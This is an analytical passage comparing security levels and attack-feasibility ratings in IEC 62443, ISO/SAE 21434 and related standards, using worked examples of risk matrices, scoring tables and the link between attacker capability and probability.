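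ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) counts 50 entries in part 4-2 at level 1, 93 at level 2, 116 at level 3 and 122 at level 4. The totals count some requirements once for each type of product, so no single product has to meet all 122. Level 2 adds 43 entries to go from covering accidents to covering the weakest deliberate attacker. Level 4 adds only six to go from an attacker with moderate resources to one with extended resources, and all six are enhancements to earlier requirements. Component requirements therefore differ much less between levels 3 and 4 than the descriptions of the two attackers might suggest.

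### A controller that falls short

Suppose a waterworks has a zone containing the controller that doses chlorine, its sensors and one operator screen. An overdose could poison customers, so the owner sets a target of level 3 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability. The dosing figures need little secrecy, so the target for confidentiality is level 1. The full target, in the order of the table of foundational requirements, is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3).

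The controller on offer has a capability of (2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3). Under the first heading, it has every level 3 function except one. It accepts a password alone and cannot pass the login to a central system that would require more. A product reaches a level only if it has every function on that level's list, so this gap leaves it at 2. A higher level under another heading would not make up for it.

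The owner can buy a different controller or add a compensating countermeasure, which is protection provided elsewhere in the system. For example, the integrator could place a server in front of the controller and require everyone to log in there with a password and a hardware token. If the integrator documents this properly, the zone can still achieve level 3. IEC considers compensating countermeasures especially important for existing plants, where equipment may stay in service for many years and cannot always support newer functions.

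The arrangement works only if the server is the only way in. If a technician can plug a laptop into the controller's service port, a stolen password is once again enough to get in, so the owner also has to lock the cabinet or disable the port. The series also does not allow access control to prevent essential functions, including those needed for safety, so an operator who sees too much chlorine going into the water has to be able to stop the pump without finding a token first.

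### Meeting the catalogue and resisting an attack

In the introduction to part 3-3, IEC (2013) describes the requirements as a checklist. The owner's target security levels determine which requirements apply, and checking how completely a design meets them gives the level it achieves. Part 3-3 specifies functions and lets suppliers decide how to provide them.

This is the main difference from the Common Criteria. If two controllers both ask for a password and a one-time code, both get the same level on the checklist, even if a programming error in one lets anyone skip the login page. A Common Criteria laboratory that found the error would fail the product, because the attack is so easy. The door unit in the earlier example, whose key an expert could extract in two weeks, might have every function on the list for level 3 or 4. A product that nobody has managed to break still gets a low level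 if it lacks one function.

Even a function that works as intended may not stop the attacker it is meant for. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to part 4-2, lists text messages as an example of an additional proof of identity. Attackers with extended resources may well be able to intercept text messages, yet a component that relied on them could pass this requirement at level 4. The draft calls the attacker descriptions "assumptions" behind the assignment of requirements to levels. That assignment rests on a committee's judgement about what such attackers can do, and certifying a product does not test that judgement.

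Part 4-1, which covers the development process, requires suppliers to carry out vulnerability testing and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in to the product. The draft amendment adds three cumulative test grades. At the first, testers run automated tools without logging in. At the second, they repeat much of this with valid credentials, which exposes more of the software. Only the third includes manual penetration testing. For fuzzing, which means sending large amounts of malformed input to an interface, the draft suggests at least eight hours per interface and protocol unless there are reasons for a different duration.

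This testing makes gross errors less likely, but its results are not on the same scale as the levels. A component passes the vulnerability scans if the supplier has corrected each finding or documented why it is irrelevant, and no remaining vulnerability exceeds the acceptable risk. Nobody has to work out how long an attacker with "moderate resources" would need. IEC (2025) also issued an evaluation method for part 4-2, with criteria for each requirement at each level, so that different evaluators can reach the same verdict on the same component.

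The draft amendment would bring the definition of a level closer to this practice. Under the older definition, as ISAGCA gives it, a security level is a measure of confidence that a system, zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. Under the new one, it is a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". The descriptions of the four levels would also change. Level 4 was described as protection against attackers with extended resources and high motivation, and would now be described as measures that "at minimum" reduce the risk of misuse by them. The new wording is more modest and more accurate, because a list of functions is not good evidence that a product has no vulnerabilities.

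CENELEC, a European standards body, wrote the amendment so that manufacturers could use part 4-2 to show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The catalogue entry, CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), gives June 2026 as the end of the consultation and August 2027 as the publication date. Until then, the 2019 edition of part 4-2 applies. Of the other central texts, part 3-3 dates from 2013, part 4-1 from 2018 and part 3-2 from 2020. Part 2-1, on the owner's security programme, has a 2024 edition. exida's *The CRA Timeline* (2026) shows international second editions of parts 4-1 and 4-2 in preparation.

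### Level 2 as a minimum

Level 1 covers only accidents and casual misuse, so a product can be certified under IEC 62443 without any claim to withstand deliberate attack. ISASecure, the certification programme run by ISA's compliance institute, therefore advises owners and suppliers to treat level 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components, citing the growing number of attackers who deliberately target industrial systems.

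Level 2 adds several requirements, including unique user accounts. Components must also prove their identity to the system, because otherwise an attacker can impersonate a sensor. Remote sessions must close after a period of inactivity or on command, whereas a level 1 product may leave them open indefinitely. Suppliers must protect the test connectors used during production, since anyone who handles the device between the factory and the plant could otherwise use them to access it. More of the software must also come with proof of its origin.

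ISASecure sells certification against these requirements through its partners' laboratories, so it has an interest in stricter ones. But the argument hardly depends on that interest, because the definition of level 1 explicitly excludes intentional attacks. The paper does not discuss when an owner should go to level 3 or 4. The certification programme has since gone further for some buyers by launching a scheme for high-criticality components in August 2026. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) presents the scheme as a way for manufacturers to meet the US National Security Agency's requirements.

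### Should levels follow consequences instead?

Some engineers think the scale measures the wrong thing. PERA, a website about a widely used reference model for industrial systems, sets out the objection in PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*. A level defined by the attacker's skill is hard to compare with the other risks a company pays to reduce. Many companies, it reports, use a scale of consequences:

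| Level | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing, or a nuisance alarm |
| 2 | slower production, more scrap, higher maintenance costs |
| 3 | production stops or equipment suffers damage |
| 4 | risk of death or destruction of major equipment |

A training module from PERA argues the case more sharply: "The boiler does not care who hacked it." A weak attacker can cause a grave accident. Suppose a safety system on a high-pressure process has a known flaw that a teenager could exploit. That is a level 2 threat on the attacker scale, but if the pressure vessel bursts, it is just as deadly as if a foreign government had sent the command. The module also argues that managers told to defend against nation states conclude that they cannot win and spend less, whereas they will pay to prevent an explosion.

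The objection is partly unfair to the standard. The definitions don't imply that weak attackers do little damage, and the owner considers consequences when choosing the target. The initial assessment under part 3-2 usually sets the probability of a successful attack to one, so that only the consequences matter. The owner may stop there only if even the worst outcome is tolerable. ISAGCA also describes methods that leave out likelihood for longer. One, from Idaho National Laboratory, starts by assuming that anyone who targets a critical system will succeed in sabotaging it. In Gas Processing News' *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity* (2025), Eric Cosman, who co-chairs the ISA committee, defended the standard's flexibility. Cosman argued that some plants face consequences they could never recover from and others only a temporary financial loss, so a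 fixed set of mandatory practices would be excessive for some and insufficient for others.

ISAGCA's example risk matrix has five rows for likelihood and three columns for severity. ISAGCA assumes that each security level reduces risk about tenfold, or roughly one row. An owner who tolerates "medium" risk and thinks an attack almost certain unless something prevents it would set different targets for the same attacker, depending on the worst outcome. If the attack could kill someone, the owner has to move down three rows to reach "medium", so the target is level 3. If the worst outcome is an injury that needs first aid, one row is enough and the target is level 1.

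But the matrix also supports the critics' answer that the owner still has to guess who might attack and why. If the owner of the lethal plant rates an attack as merely "possible", the calculation starts in the middle row and has to move down only one row, so the target falls from level 3 to level 1. A vessel that could kill people is then protected only against casual mistakes, based on an estimate that nobody can check. ISAGCA itself notes that weaker attackers may catch up with nation states as technology changes, so an estimate that was right when the plant opened can become wrong during its lifetime.

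The disagreement is therefore about whether a low estimate of likelihood can justify a lower target security level. The reasons for grading effort are that attackers choose, adapt and repeat their attacks, and leave no stable record. These are also reasons to distrust a low estimate of likelihood, so PERA has the better argument where lives are at stake.

Its remedy is less convincing. PERA would give level 4 protection to any system that controls a critical valve, but the list of level 4 protections is based on assumptions about attackers. Most of what would stop the teenager is already in the level 2 list or in a software update. The two scales also use the same numbers, so "level 4" may mean unrelated things for a supplier's product and a company's zone. Some of the best protection against a burst vessel is in neither list. For example, a mechanical relief valve that no command can hold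 shut makes the consequence less severe whoever the attacker is.

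## Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO and SAE International, an association of engineers, published ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021 as a joint cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Companies that follow it rate an attack on the harm it would do and on how easy it is to carry out, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The second rating, called the attack feasibility rating, has four steps from very low to high. Feasibility falls as attack potential rises, so an attack that takes little effort has high feasibility.

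UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system and carry out a risk assessment of the vehicle to get type approval, the official permission they need before selling a new model. In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and first registrations since July 2024, according to Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) expected the industry to adopt it widely to satisfy the regulation.

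### From a brake message to a risk value

The rating is one step in threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses a car's brakes as an example. The asset is the data that controls the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it. The damage scenario is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason. The threat scenario is that someone sends forged messages over the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units.

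Engineers then look for attack paths, the sequences of steps that would carry out the threat. One path might start at the car's mobile data connection and another at the diagnostic socket under the dashboard. They rate the feasibility of each path and usually keep the highest rating, just as a single easy attack is enough to fail a product under the Common Criteria. Separately, they rate the impact of the damage scenario on road users, from negligible to severe, in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

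The two ratings meet in a risk matrix. Companies may design their own, but the standard gives this example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The company finally decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The standard sets no risk value above which a company must act. Costantino and colleagues count this as a weakness, since two companies can treat the same risk in the same kind of part differently. Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that, in their experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher. A company using that threshold would do nothing about an attack that could kill people if its engineers rated the attack's feasibility as very low. Whether a company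 acts can therefore depend on the feasibility rating, which the standard defines by effort, although Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it as the "likelihood" of the attack path.

### Three methods in one annex

The standard fixes the number and names of the feasibility levels but lets companies choose how to assign them. Annex G gives three example methods.

The attack potential method adds up points for the five factors of the Common Criteria. The values below are those Breier and Hou take from the 2021 edition:

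| Factor | Levels, with points in brackets |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
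| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Most of these numbers match the Common Criteria handbook, but the time scale has fewer steps, so the score jumps sharply after one month. Suppose an expert (6 points) with unlimited access, public information and standard equipment needs 30 days for an attack. The total is 10, which means high feasibility. If the expert needs 35 days, the total is 23, which means low feasibility. The handbook has a separate step for up to two months, worth 7 points. With that step, the 35-day attack would score 13 and still rate as high feasibility.

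Published accounts disagree about how many points to assign for time. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting give 0 points for a week, 1 for a month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years. Their scale probably comes from a draft of the standard, because they cite a table numbered I.7. The contents list of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles -- Cybersecurity engineering* (2020), the draft that went out for voting, puts the feasibility guidance in Annex I, but the published edition has it in Annex G. EVITA, an older European method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives 10 points for up to six months.

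An engineer who copies the wrong table can change an attack's feasibility rating by two levels. For example, a five-month attack by a proficient person with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access scores 24 on the published scale, 17 with EVITA's value for time, and 11 on the scale from the draft. In the standard's bands, these totals correspond to low, medium and high feasibility.

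The CVSS method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme for rating software flaws. It takes only the part of the scheme that measures exploitability:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

| Letter | Meaning | Hardest case for the attacker | Easiest case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | attack vector, or where the attacker must be | physical contact (0.20) | anywhere on the network (0.85) |
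| C | attack complexity | high (0.44) | low (0.77) |
| P | privileges the attacker needs beforehand | high (0.27) | none (0.85) |
| U | user interaction | a user must do something (0.62) | none (0.85) |

The easiest network attack has an exploitability score, E, of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. (Abouelnaga and Jakobs print 0.75 as the highest value of V, the attack vector, but that would give a maximum of only 3.43.) Thresholds convert E into the four feasibility levels, with scores up to 1.05 rated very low. The formula leaves out working time and the price of equipment, so it describes how an attack reaches its target more than the resources the attacker has.

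The attack vector method rates feasibility by the attacker's position alone, which takes seconds. An attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent position such as Bluetooth range has medium, a local one has low, and one that needs physical access has very low. Lautenbach and colleagues recommend a similar shortcut, but only for deciding which threats to examine first.

### One window, opposite answers

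The three methods can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. Costantino and colleagues analyse an electric car window with a sensor that stops the glass when it meets a hand. Disabling the sensor could severely injure someone. An attacker could disable it remotely through the car's network connection or by plugging into the diagnostic port.

They estimate that the remote attack requires up to six months, a proficient attacker, restricted knowledge, specialised equipment and a moderate window of opportunity. The attack through the port requires the same skill and knowledge, up to a week and standard equipment, but its window of opportunity is difficult. They score these estimates on their own evenly spaced scale, which gives low feasibility for the remote attack and medium for the attack through the port. The standard's example values and matrix give the results below if the remote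 attack arrives over the internet.

| | Remote attack | Attack through the port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack potential method | 31 points, very low | 17 points, medium |
| Resulting risk value | 2 | 4 |
| Attack vector method | high | very low |
| Resulting risk value | 5 | 2 |

A company that acts on values of 3 and above would secure the diagnostic port if it used attack potential, and the network connection if it used the attack vector. Both choices follow the standard. Costantino and colleagues also cite a study by Powley and colleagues, who tested the three methods as they stood in the draft standard. Powley and colleagues concluded that the methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, so a poor choice of method can lead to misinformed decisions. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies' compliance with the standard, also think the three methods would hardly ever produce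 the same values.

### Attacks that need physical access

Breier and Hou examined how the three methods treat attacks on electronics. An attacker may work out a key from a chip's power consumption, as in the bank card example, or read the chip's memory through a debug port that the maker left open after production. In fault injection, a brief voltage dip or electromagnetic pulse makes the chip skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unauthorised software. Tools for causing voltage faults start at tens of dollars.

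The attack vector method gives all of these a very low rating by definition. The CVSS method also rates them very low, because V is 0.20 for a physical attack and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556. E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and the very low band extends to 1.05, so a physical attack always falls in that band. A network attack can also fall in it if the attack is complex and needs both high privileges and a user's help.

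These two methods therefore cannot distinguish a key inside a tested secure chip from a key behind an open debug port, even if that key works on every car in the fleet. In the example matrix, both get a risk value of 1 or 2. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider threats that include cryptographic key extraction, leftover debug ports and hardware tampering, but a manufacturer using these methods can consider such threats and never find one that needs action.

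The attack potential method has no such ceiling, but its results depend heavily on which attacker the engineers imagine. Breier and Hou rated four attacks on chips without specific countermeasures, using reference values they derived from published attacks:

| Attack | First attacker, with own unit | Follower with own unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower with someone else's car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
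| reading memory through an open port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| voltage fault on an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| electromagnetic fault on a check of new software | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The last row contains all four ratings. The first person to attempt the electromagnetic attack needs up to six months to find the right position and moment (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27. Someone using the published procedure needs the same skill and equipment but only a week (1), so the total falls to 11. The lower total assumes unlimited access, which the car's owner has, as does anyone who buys the same part second-hand. A mechanic has the car for hours or days, which adds 4 points. A stranger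 would have to remove the control unit and put it back unnoticed, which adds 10.

If the impact is major, the attack's risk value ranges from 1 to 4 even though the chip is the same. The smartcard method limits part of this problem by scoring identification and exploitation separately, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do.

Other analysts could reasonably choose different reference values, as the two authors acknowledge, but the spread would remain large because it comes mainly from the standard's own scale. Time alone can change a total by 19 points and access by 10, while the medium and low bands are only 6 and 5 points wide. Some of the variation is also legitimate, since an owner who wants to defeat a speed limiter has an easier task than a thief in a car park. The rating becomes arbitrary when the analyst does not specify the attacker.

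### Why analysts disagree

The window of opportunity factor causes the most trouble in practice. Lautenbach and colleagues revised HEAVENS, a risk assessment method that several vehicle companies use, partly because practitioners reported that they discussed the factor's meaning at length and that different groups interpreted it differently. The factor mixes how close an attacker must get with how long the access lasts. An attacker may have hours with a car parked overnight but must stand beside it, while a remote service that runs for a few seconds a day is reachable from anywhere in the world, though only very briefly. The revised method rates closeness and duration separately before combining them.

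Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described similar problems in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, after their first months of applying the standard at a parts supplier. Breier and Hou report that the team found the attack potential method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently. Breier and Hou also summarise Kamtam and colleagues (2025), who found that this factor fails to separate remote attacks from physical ones and who estimate it by simulation instead of asking experts.

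The original HEAVENS method leaves out elapsed time, treating it as secondary. Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the attack potential method for all 256 combinations of the other four factors and got the same feasibility rating in 189. They set the missing time score at half the sum of the other four scores. Some of the agreement follows from that assumption, and the comparison does not show how real time estimates would affect the level of agreement.

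A rating can also change abruptly when an attack turns out to need less knowledge of the vehicle. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a simulation in which false sensor data steered a small electric vehicle out of its lane. Earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker had the maker's confidential design data. This one achieved a comparable effect without it. Removing that requirement cut the attack's score by 13 points and raised its feasibility from low to high. A simulated benchmark vehicle is weak evidence about cars on the road, but the result shows how a company can rate an attack as difficult only because nobody has yet looked for an easier version.

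ud din and Ahmed also found that the risk value ignored a difference a defender would care about. Intrusion detection systems raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time during their attack, and 66% to 100% of the time during cruder ones. The standard calculation still gave the maximum risk value both to their attack and to four of the cruder ones, because it does not explicitly count whether the car's own monitoring would notice.

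### No credit without evidence

Breier and Hou argue that rating the feasibility of a hardware attack as very low implies that the chip resists it. Engineers cannot determine this from a diagram of the vehicle's electronics. Breier and Hou therefore propose that engineers give no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it, and meanwhile assume that the attacker is following a known method and has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage.

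Analysts need more evidence when the stakes are higher. For minor cases, they may argue that the attack is irrelevant and record their assumptions. If the impact is major or severe but confined to one vehicle, they need documents, such as a summary of a laboratory's evaluation. They need reviewable test results from a production-representative unit if the attack would also expose a secret that other vehicles share, or defeat a check that other protections depend on, such as the one that verifies software at start-up. A published attack on a similar chip raises the requirement from documents to tests. A supplier's description of its countermeasures earns no credit at any level, because it shows that protection exists but not how strong it is.

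One of their worked examples concerns keys that authenticate messages inside a single vehicle. Without evidence, power analysis of the chip scores 8 points, so feasibility is high and, with severe impact, the risk value is 5. The supplier then provides a summary of a leakage evaluation that covers this chip in this configuration. The summary supports an estimate of up to six months of expert work. The chip has not changed, but the new information raises the score to 27, which lowers feasibility to very low and the risk value to 2.

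The method also saves engineers the cost of unnecessary tests. If an attacker can get the same key through a debug port as through power analysis, with no more time, skill or equipment, engineers close the port first and reassess the power analysis attack afterwards. In another example, where a redesign costs less than testing whether the attack is feasible, the manufacturer replaces a diagnostic secret shared by all its cars with certificates, so the control unit no longer holds a shared secret to steal.

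The two authors checked the new rules against ten published attacks on automotive components from 2008 to 2025. In seven, the attackers got in through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. The attack vector and CVSS methods give all ten a very low rating. If each had at least major impact, the new rules would have required tests in eight cases and documents in two. This is evidence that the rules catch real attacks, but the authors chose the cases. Because every attack in the set succeeded, it also cannot show how often the rules would require expensive tests of chips that were already sound. The authors have not measured whether independent analysts who use the rules reach the same answer.

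### Rigour and resistance as separate scales

Annex E of the standard has another scale, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which runs from 1 to 4 and describes how rigorously a company must carry out its security work. Engineers derive the CAL from the impact of an attack and the attack vector, and assign it to a security goal. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its CAL, and each control unit gets the highest CAL among its requirements. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) explains that the level should rest on stable factors because risk can change over time.

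A higher cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) means more kinds of checks, or more thorough ones. It can also mean that reviewers must be more independent of the people whose work they review. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) proposes a three-level scheme modelled on functional safety. CAL1 would require no cybersecurity assessment. At CAL2, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. At CAL3, the assessor would have to be independent of those people's whole department, including its budget and its authority to release the product.

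Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) adds a requirement for how hard the product must be to attack. It is the feasibility rating an attack should have once protective measures are in place. In Lightman's example, a car maker buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and does not want to show the supplier its design. It asks for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, which means the supplier must reduce the feasibility of an attack to medium but can choose how.

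The two scales have to be separate because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. One team may document and review every step of its work on a lock that only has to stop a casual thief, while another may claim that its chip would withstand experts for a year and have no test to prove it. Annex E encourages the second combination for physical attacks, because its example assigns them CAL1 for moderate or major impact and CAL2 for severe impact, the lowest level available for each impact rating. A manufacturer could therefore set a demanding TAF for a key in a control unit and require very little work to confirm it. Breier and Hou's evidence rules would prevent this, since they can require a laboratory test even where the CAL is low.

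ISO and SAE have been developing both scales in a separate document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, since November 2022. The draft that Lightman described in June 2025 reduces the CALs to three (basic, intermediate and advanced) and defines them by the activities a company performs and their depth, formality and independence. It sets requirements for determining and using CALs, but puts TAF in an informative annex, so its use is optional for suppliers and customers. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. The German standards body DIN lists the document, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), as a draft dated July 2026, and in October Breier and Hou still described it as under publication. The PAS will be valid for three years and can be extended once for three more.

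This separation differs from the Common Criteria, whose evaluation assurance levels combine development requirements with an AVA_VAN level, so that a laboratory attacks the finished product. Neither a CAL nor a TAF by itself requires an outside laboratory. Wooderson asks whether CALs should be linked to independent evaluation, for example under SESIP, a scheme for the chips in connected devices. Suppliers could then share the cost by reusing one another's results. The usual objections are that evaluation is slow and expensive, that cars contain too many kinds of parts, and that makers would have to disclose their designs to a laboratory.

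## What a capability level says about probability, and whether its points can be added

All three standards grade effort, but a plant owner or car maker has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how likely the harm is. A capability-based level can help with that decision only when combined with information about attackers that no laboratory has.

### The level as a conditional

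A pass at AVA_VAN.3 means that if an attacker has no more than Enhanced-Basic attack potential, the attacks the laboratory considered will fail against this product in its intended environment. It does not cover attacks that nobody thought of. It also does not cover stronger attackers, because, as CSEC points out, evaluators are not expected to test attacks beyond the assumed attacker's means. A Moderate attacker might succeed once in a hundred attempts or every time. The meaning of a pass also does not depend on how many Enhanced-Basic attackers try, or how often.

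An IEC security level has the same form but weaker support, because it rests on a committee's judgement rather than the laboratory's attacks. An automotive feasibility rating gives the minimum time, skill and so on that anyone would need to follow a single attack path.

To get from a level to a probability, an owner needs two figures for each class of attacker: the chance *a* that the class attacks within a year, and the chance *s* that its attack succeeds. If every successful attack does harm, then

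P(harm in a year) ≈ a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

The sum overstates the probability, because two classes could succeed in the same year, but the error is small when the figures are small.

The door unit from the earlier example passes AVA_VAN.3 because extracting its key requires Moderate potential. Suppose an accountant's office and a defence contractor install identical units. The figures below are invented.

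| Attacker class | Chance of success (s) | Accountant: chance of attack (a) | Accountant: a × s | Contractor: chance of attack (a) | Contractor: a × s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.1000 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0450 |
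| Total | | | 0.0019 | | 0.1463 |

The accountant and the contractor use the same product with the same certificate, but the accountant's risk is about 1 in 530 a year and the contractor's is about 1 in 7. The certificate supports only the two small success probabilities, which are above zero because the laboratory may have missed something. The 0.5 and 0.9 are guesses, and they account for nearly all of the contractor's risk.

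Now suppose both buy a unit at AVA_VAN.5 that cuts the chance of success to 0.01 for Moderate attackers and 0.05 for High ones. The contractor's risk falls to about 1 in 170, which is a large improvement but still three times the accountant's risk with the weaker unit. A higher level reduces the risk for a given owner facing given attackers, but it doesn't show which of two owners is safer.

### Is effort a hidden likelihood?

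IT security specialists commonly use a risk matrix with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) reproduces one based on ISO 27005, a general standard for information security risk. It also quotes guidance from the US standards agency NIST, under which analysts typically judge the likelihood of a deliberate attack from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. ISO/SAE 21434 keeps the matrix but replaces likelihood with feasibility, which covers the capability an attack requires but not intent or targeting.

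This can reasonably be called a hidden likelihood. A company using the automotive matrix gives a lethal attack a lower risk value if the attack is difficult, even though the difficulty does not make the crash any less severe. The obvious reason to worry less is that fewer people will be able to carry out the attack, which is a claim about likelihood.

Something similar can happen with residual vulnerabilities in the Common Criteria. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency propose a quick way to sort newly discovered flaws in certified products into residual and non-residual. They take "residual" to mean that the risk is acceptable. Extracting the door unit's key is a residual vulnerability at both sites in the example, but few people would call a 1 in 7 chance of a break-in acceptable.

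The case against comes from the safety specialist Peter Ladkin. Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, argues that probability is the wrong concept for security and proposes one based on possibility. The proposal grades a vulnerability by how few barriers remain before someone can use it:

1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but no exploit exists.
3. An exploit exists.
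4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the system.
5. The exploit is in the system and only has to run.

Risk then depends on this grade, the severity of the hazard, whether the attack requires changing the system, and whether a person has to trigger it. Whether anyone attempts the attack depends on social factors, which can change while the system stays the same. Ladkin asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that an intruder has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something.

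Feasibility does differ from likelihood in this respect. If every car thief stopped stealing, stealing a car would be just as feasible but much less likely. This justifies the feasibility rating itself, but not its use in the matrix, because ranking attacks by feasibility approximates ranking them by likelihood only if roughly the same people want to carry out all of them. Suppose two attacks on a car are equally feasible and would cost the owner the same amount. One lets a thief drive the car away, while the other permanently disables it and benefits nobody. The matrix gives both the same risk value, although the theft will surely be more common.

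Ladkin's objection to probability also goes too far for flaws that are already public. Malacario and colleagues suggest using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which they describe as estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 12 months of its disclosure. Such estimates need many past cases, so they do little to predict whether someone will attack a particular waterworks.

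### Methods that use both

ENISA's *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues, 2021) rates probability and attack potential separately. It is designed for a whole sector deciding how strongly to protect its systems.

The sector's members first rate the impact and probability of an incident, each from 1 to 5, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk class from 1 to 5. They use what they know about attackers' motives to rate the probability. They then rate the attack potential of likely attackers from 1 to 5, based on means and opportunity. The higher of the risk class and the attack potential sets the security level.

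For example, a minor incident that is highly unlikely has a risk class of 2. If the attackers who might cause it have an attack potential of 4, the security level is 4. A low probability estimate therefore cannot justify protection that the expected attacker could defeat. A catastrophic incident gets level 5 even if it is highly unlikely and the attacker is unskilled. Andrukiewicz and colleagues chose this rule because people often misjudge low probabilities.

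The method is so cautious that it loses some of its usefulness, since 17 of the matrix's 25 cells are in the top two risk classes. A sector may depart from the default if it records its reasons. The method also has a gap at attack potential 5, which corresponds to "Beyond High" in the Common Criteria, for which no AVA_VAN level exists. Andrukiewicz and colleagues suggest combining several strong controls, but warn that this may only slow the attacker enough for someone to notice and respond.

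Aviation tied security levels to likelihood more directly. *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) describes ED-202, an airworthiness security process from 2010. ED-202 graded a protective function from E to A by how many steps the function reduced the likelihood of an attack scenario. The steps matched those in aircraft safety, from "frequent" (more than once in 1,000 flight hours) to "extremely improbable" (less than once in a billion). A function that lowered a scenario's likelihood three steps, from "frequent" to "extremely remote", got level B.

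This makes a security level an explicit claim about how often attacks succeed, which is hard to support. Moving three steps down from "frequent" means reducing successful attacks at least 10,000-fold. A penetration test cannot show that, and someone still has to estimate how often attackers would have succeeded without the protection. Blanquart and colleagues proposed linking the levels to AVA_VAN, but acknowledged that the final effect would still depend on the likelihood and type of attacks.

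### Security levels and safety integrity levels

Braband found no simple match between IEC security levels (SLs) and safety integrity levels (SILs), although both run from 1 to 4 and often apply to the same equipment. Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, called equating levels from different standards a common mistake, referring to avionics and car standards.

Safety and security requirements overlap most at SL 1, since safety engineers already have to consider operator errors and foreseeable misuse. Braband compared the 41 requirements for SL 1 in part 3-3 of IEC 62443 with railway safety standards. Those standards directly covered more than half, and railway systems usually met about another quarter as good practice. The remaining quarter mainly concerned availability and the ability to trace actions. Braband proposed including all 41 in the specification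 of every safety-related signalling system, which would make a separate security certificate at SL 1 unnecessary.

A 2015 draft of part 3-2 went further and calculated the target level from the risk. The engineer rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get a risk R. The draft set the tolerable risk at 4 and gave the formula

target SL = min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋)

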